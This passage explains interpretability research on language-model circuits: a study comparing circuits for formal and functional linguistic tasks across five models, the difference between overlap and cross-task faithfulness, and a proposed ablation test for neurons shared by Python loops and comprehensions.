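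Hands and wrists are the visual equivalent of a word-level cue, so certification might also remove word detectors, but only if some of the examples lack the word. If every loop prompt contains `for`, a detector of that word will pass certification.

### Ten tasks in five models

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, compares circuits between tasks on a larger scale. Neuroscientists have evidence that one network in the brain handles many aspects of language but not reasoning. The paper tests whether language models have a similar division, using five "formal" tasks about the rules of language, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five "functional" tasks that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming capitals.

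They used 500 prompts per task and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, where a circuit is a set of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, which is the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task's prompts.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
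|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for formal tasks overlapped barely more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. Cross-task faithfulness separated the two kinds of task more clearly, and grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks together. The division was clearer still for circuits made of whole components or of single entries in the components' outputs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle call these entries neurons, but they are not neurons of the MLP's hidden layer.

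Even so, a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. This is evidence that formal tasks share some mechanisms, but not that the model has a single language module.

An overlap of 0.15 is more substantial than it looks. Circuits built from random edge scores, then trimmed so that every edge lay on a path through the model, mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. Even the circuits for three nearly identical tasks about increasing numbers overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31 in Llama-3 8B. A difference in size also limits the overlap. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for word categories ("Roses are a type of") contained 4.75%. Two circuits of those sizes can overlap by at most 0.71 / 4.75 ≈ 0.15, when the larger contains all of the smaller.

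Some of the overlap has little to do with any particular task. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all tasks connected one MLP block to another. These common edges account for only part of the overlap, since removing them reduced the median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### When the two measures disagree

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can differ widely because overlap counts every edge equally, whatever its effect on the task. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, giving a Jaccard overlap of 20 / 180 ≈ 0.11. The first circuit may still perform the second task well if those 20 edges carry most of the effect on that task. If the circuits instead share 90 edges, their overlap is 90 / 110 ≈ 0.82, but cross-task faithfulness could be close to zero if the first circuit lacks an edge that is the only route from the subject to the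 verb.

When a model has spare mechanisms, two circuits can also have low overlap but high faithfulness, because each may be enough for the same task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found this combination in Llama-3 8B when they rewrote the task about years as "1842 < 18", with no sentence around it. The circuits for the two versions overlapped very little, but their cross-task faithfulness suggested that they were highly similar.

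Overlap measures whether two circuits contain the same components, while cross-task faithfulness shows whether the components found for one task are enough for another. Cross-task faithfulness has two biases. Larger circuits tend to do better on any task, and a circuit can score well because it leaves out components that work against the correct answer. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size would help with the size bias.

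Neither measure predicts what will happen if a developer removes the shared parts, because the model may have a backup mechanism. To find out whether two concepts depend on the same neurons, one has to ablate those neurons and test both concepts.

### Testing two concepts that share neurons

Loops and comprehensions are a good example because both use `for`. A researcher could test in four steps whether their shared neurons respond to that word or to something else.

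1. Select neurons for each concept from two separate samples of prompts, to get a ceiling, and for several unrelated constructs, to get a floor.
2. Match the vocabulary by giving each concept comparison prompts with the same words but neither concept, such as `# search for x in items`. Select the neurons again and recompute the overlap.
3. If the overlap is still above the floor, fix the shared neurons at their averages on ordinary code.
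4. Measure how much the loss rises on both concepts, on a control with the same words, and on unrelated code. Repeat this with random sets of equally active neurons.

In the second step, each concept's prompts have to match their own comparison prompts in vocabulary. Making the loop prompts more like the comprehension prompts would be counterproductive, because more word detectors would enter both lists. The comparison prompts for loops also shouldn't contain comprehensions, as some of Wilam's did, because that artificially lowers the overlap.

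If the overlap falls to the floor, the shared words probably caused it. If it doesn't, the ablation can use three prompts that all continue with `in`:

| Test | Prompt ends with |
|---|---|
| Loop | `for x` |
| Comprehension | `[x * 2 for x` |
| Word-matched control | `# search for x` |

The word `for` helps to predict `in` in all three, so removing word detectors should harm all of them. The comments have to be ones where the full model already gives `in` a high probability, or there would be little to lose. These are the main patterns, with "worse" meaning a larger rise in loss than random sets cause:

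| Loop | Comprehension | Comment | Unrelated code | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Same | Same | The shared neurons do something that both constructs need. |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Same | They serve the word `for`. |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | They have a general role in the model. |
| Worse | Same | Same | Same | The model needs them for loops, but they only correlate with comprehensions or have a backup there. |
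| Same | Same | Same | Same | The model doesn't need them, or other neurons compensate. |

Even with the first pattern, the neurons might only distinguish keywords in code from words in prose, rather than represent stepping through a collection. Testing the same ablation on `import numpy`, which often continues with `as`, would help to separate the two, because the ablation should make the model worse at predicting `as` only if the neurons represent code keywords. The researcher could also test `map(f, items)`, which applies a function to each item without using `for`. If the ablation makes the model worse at predicting code that depends on applying the function to each item, the neurons probably represent something more general than `for` or `map`.
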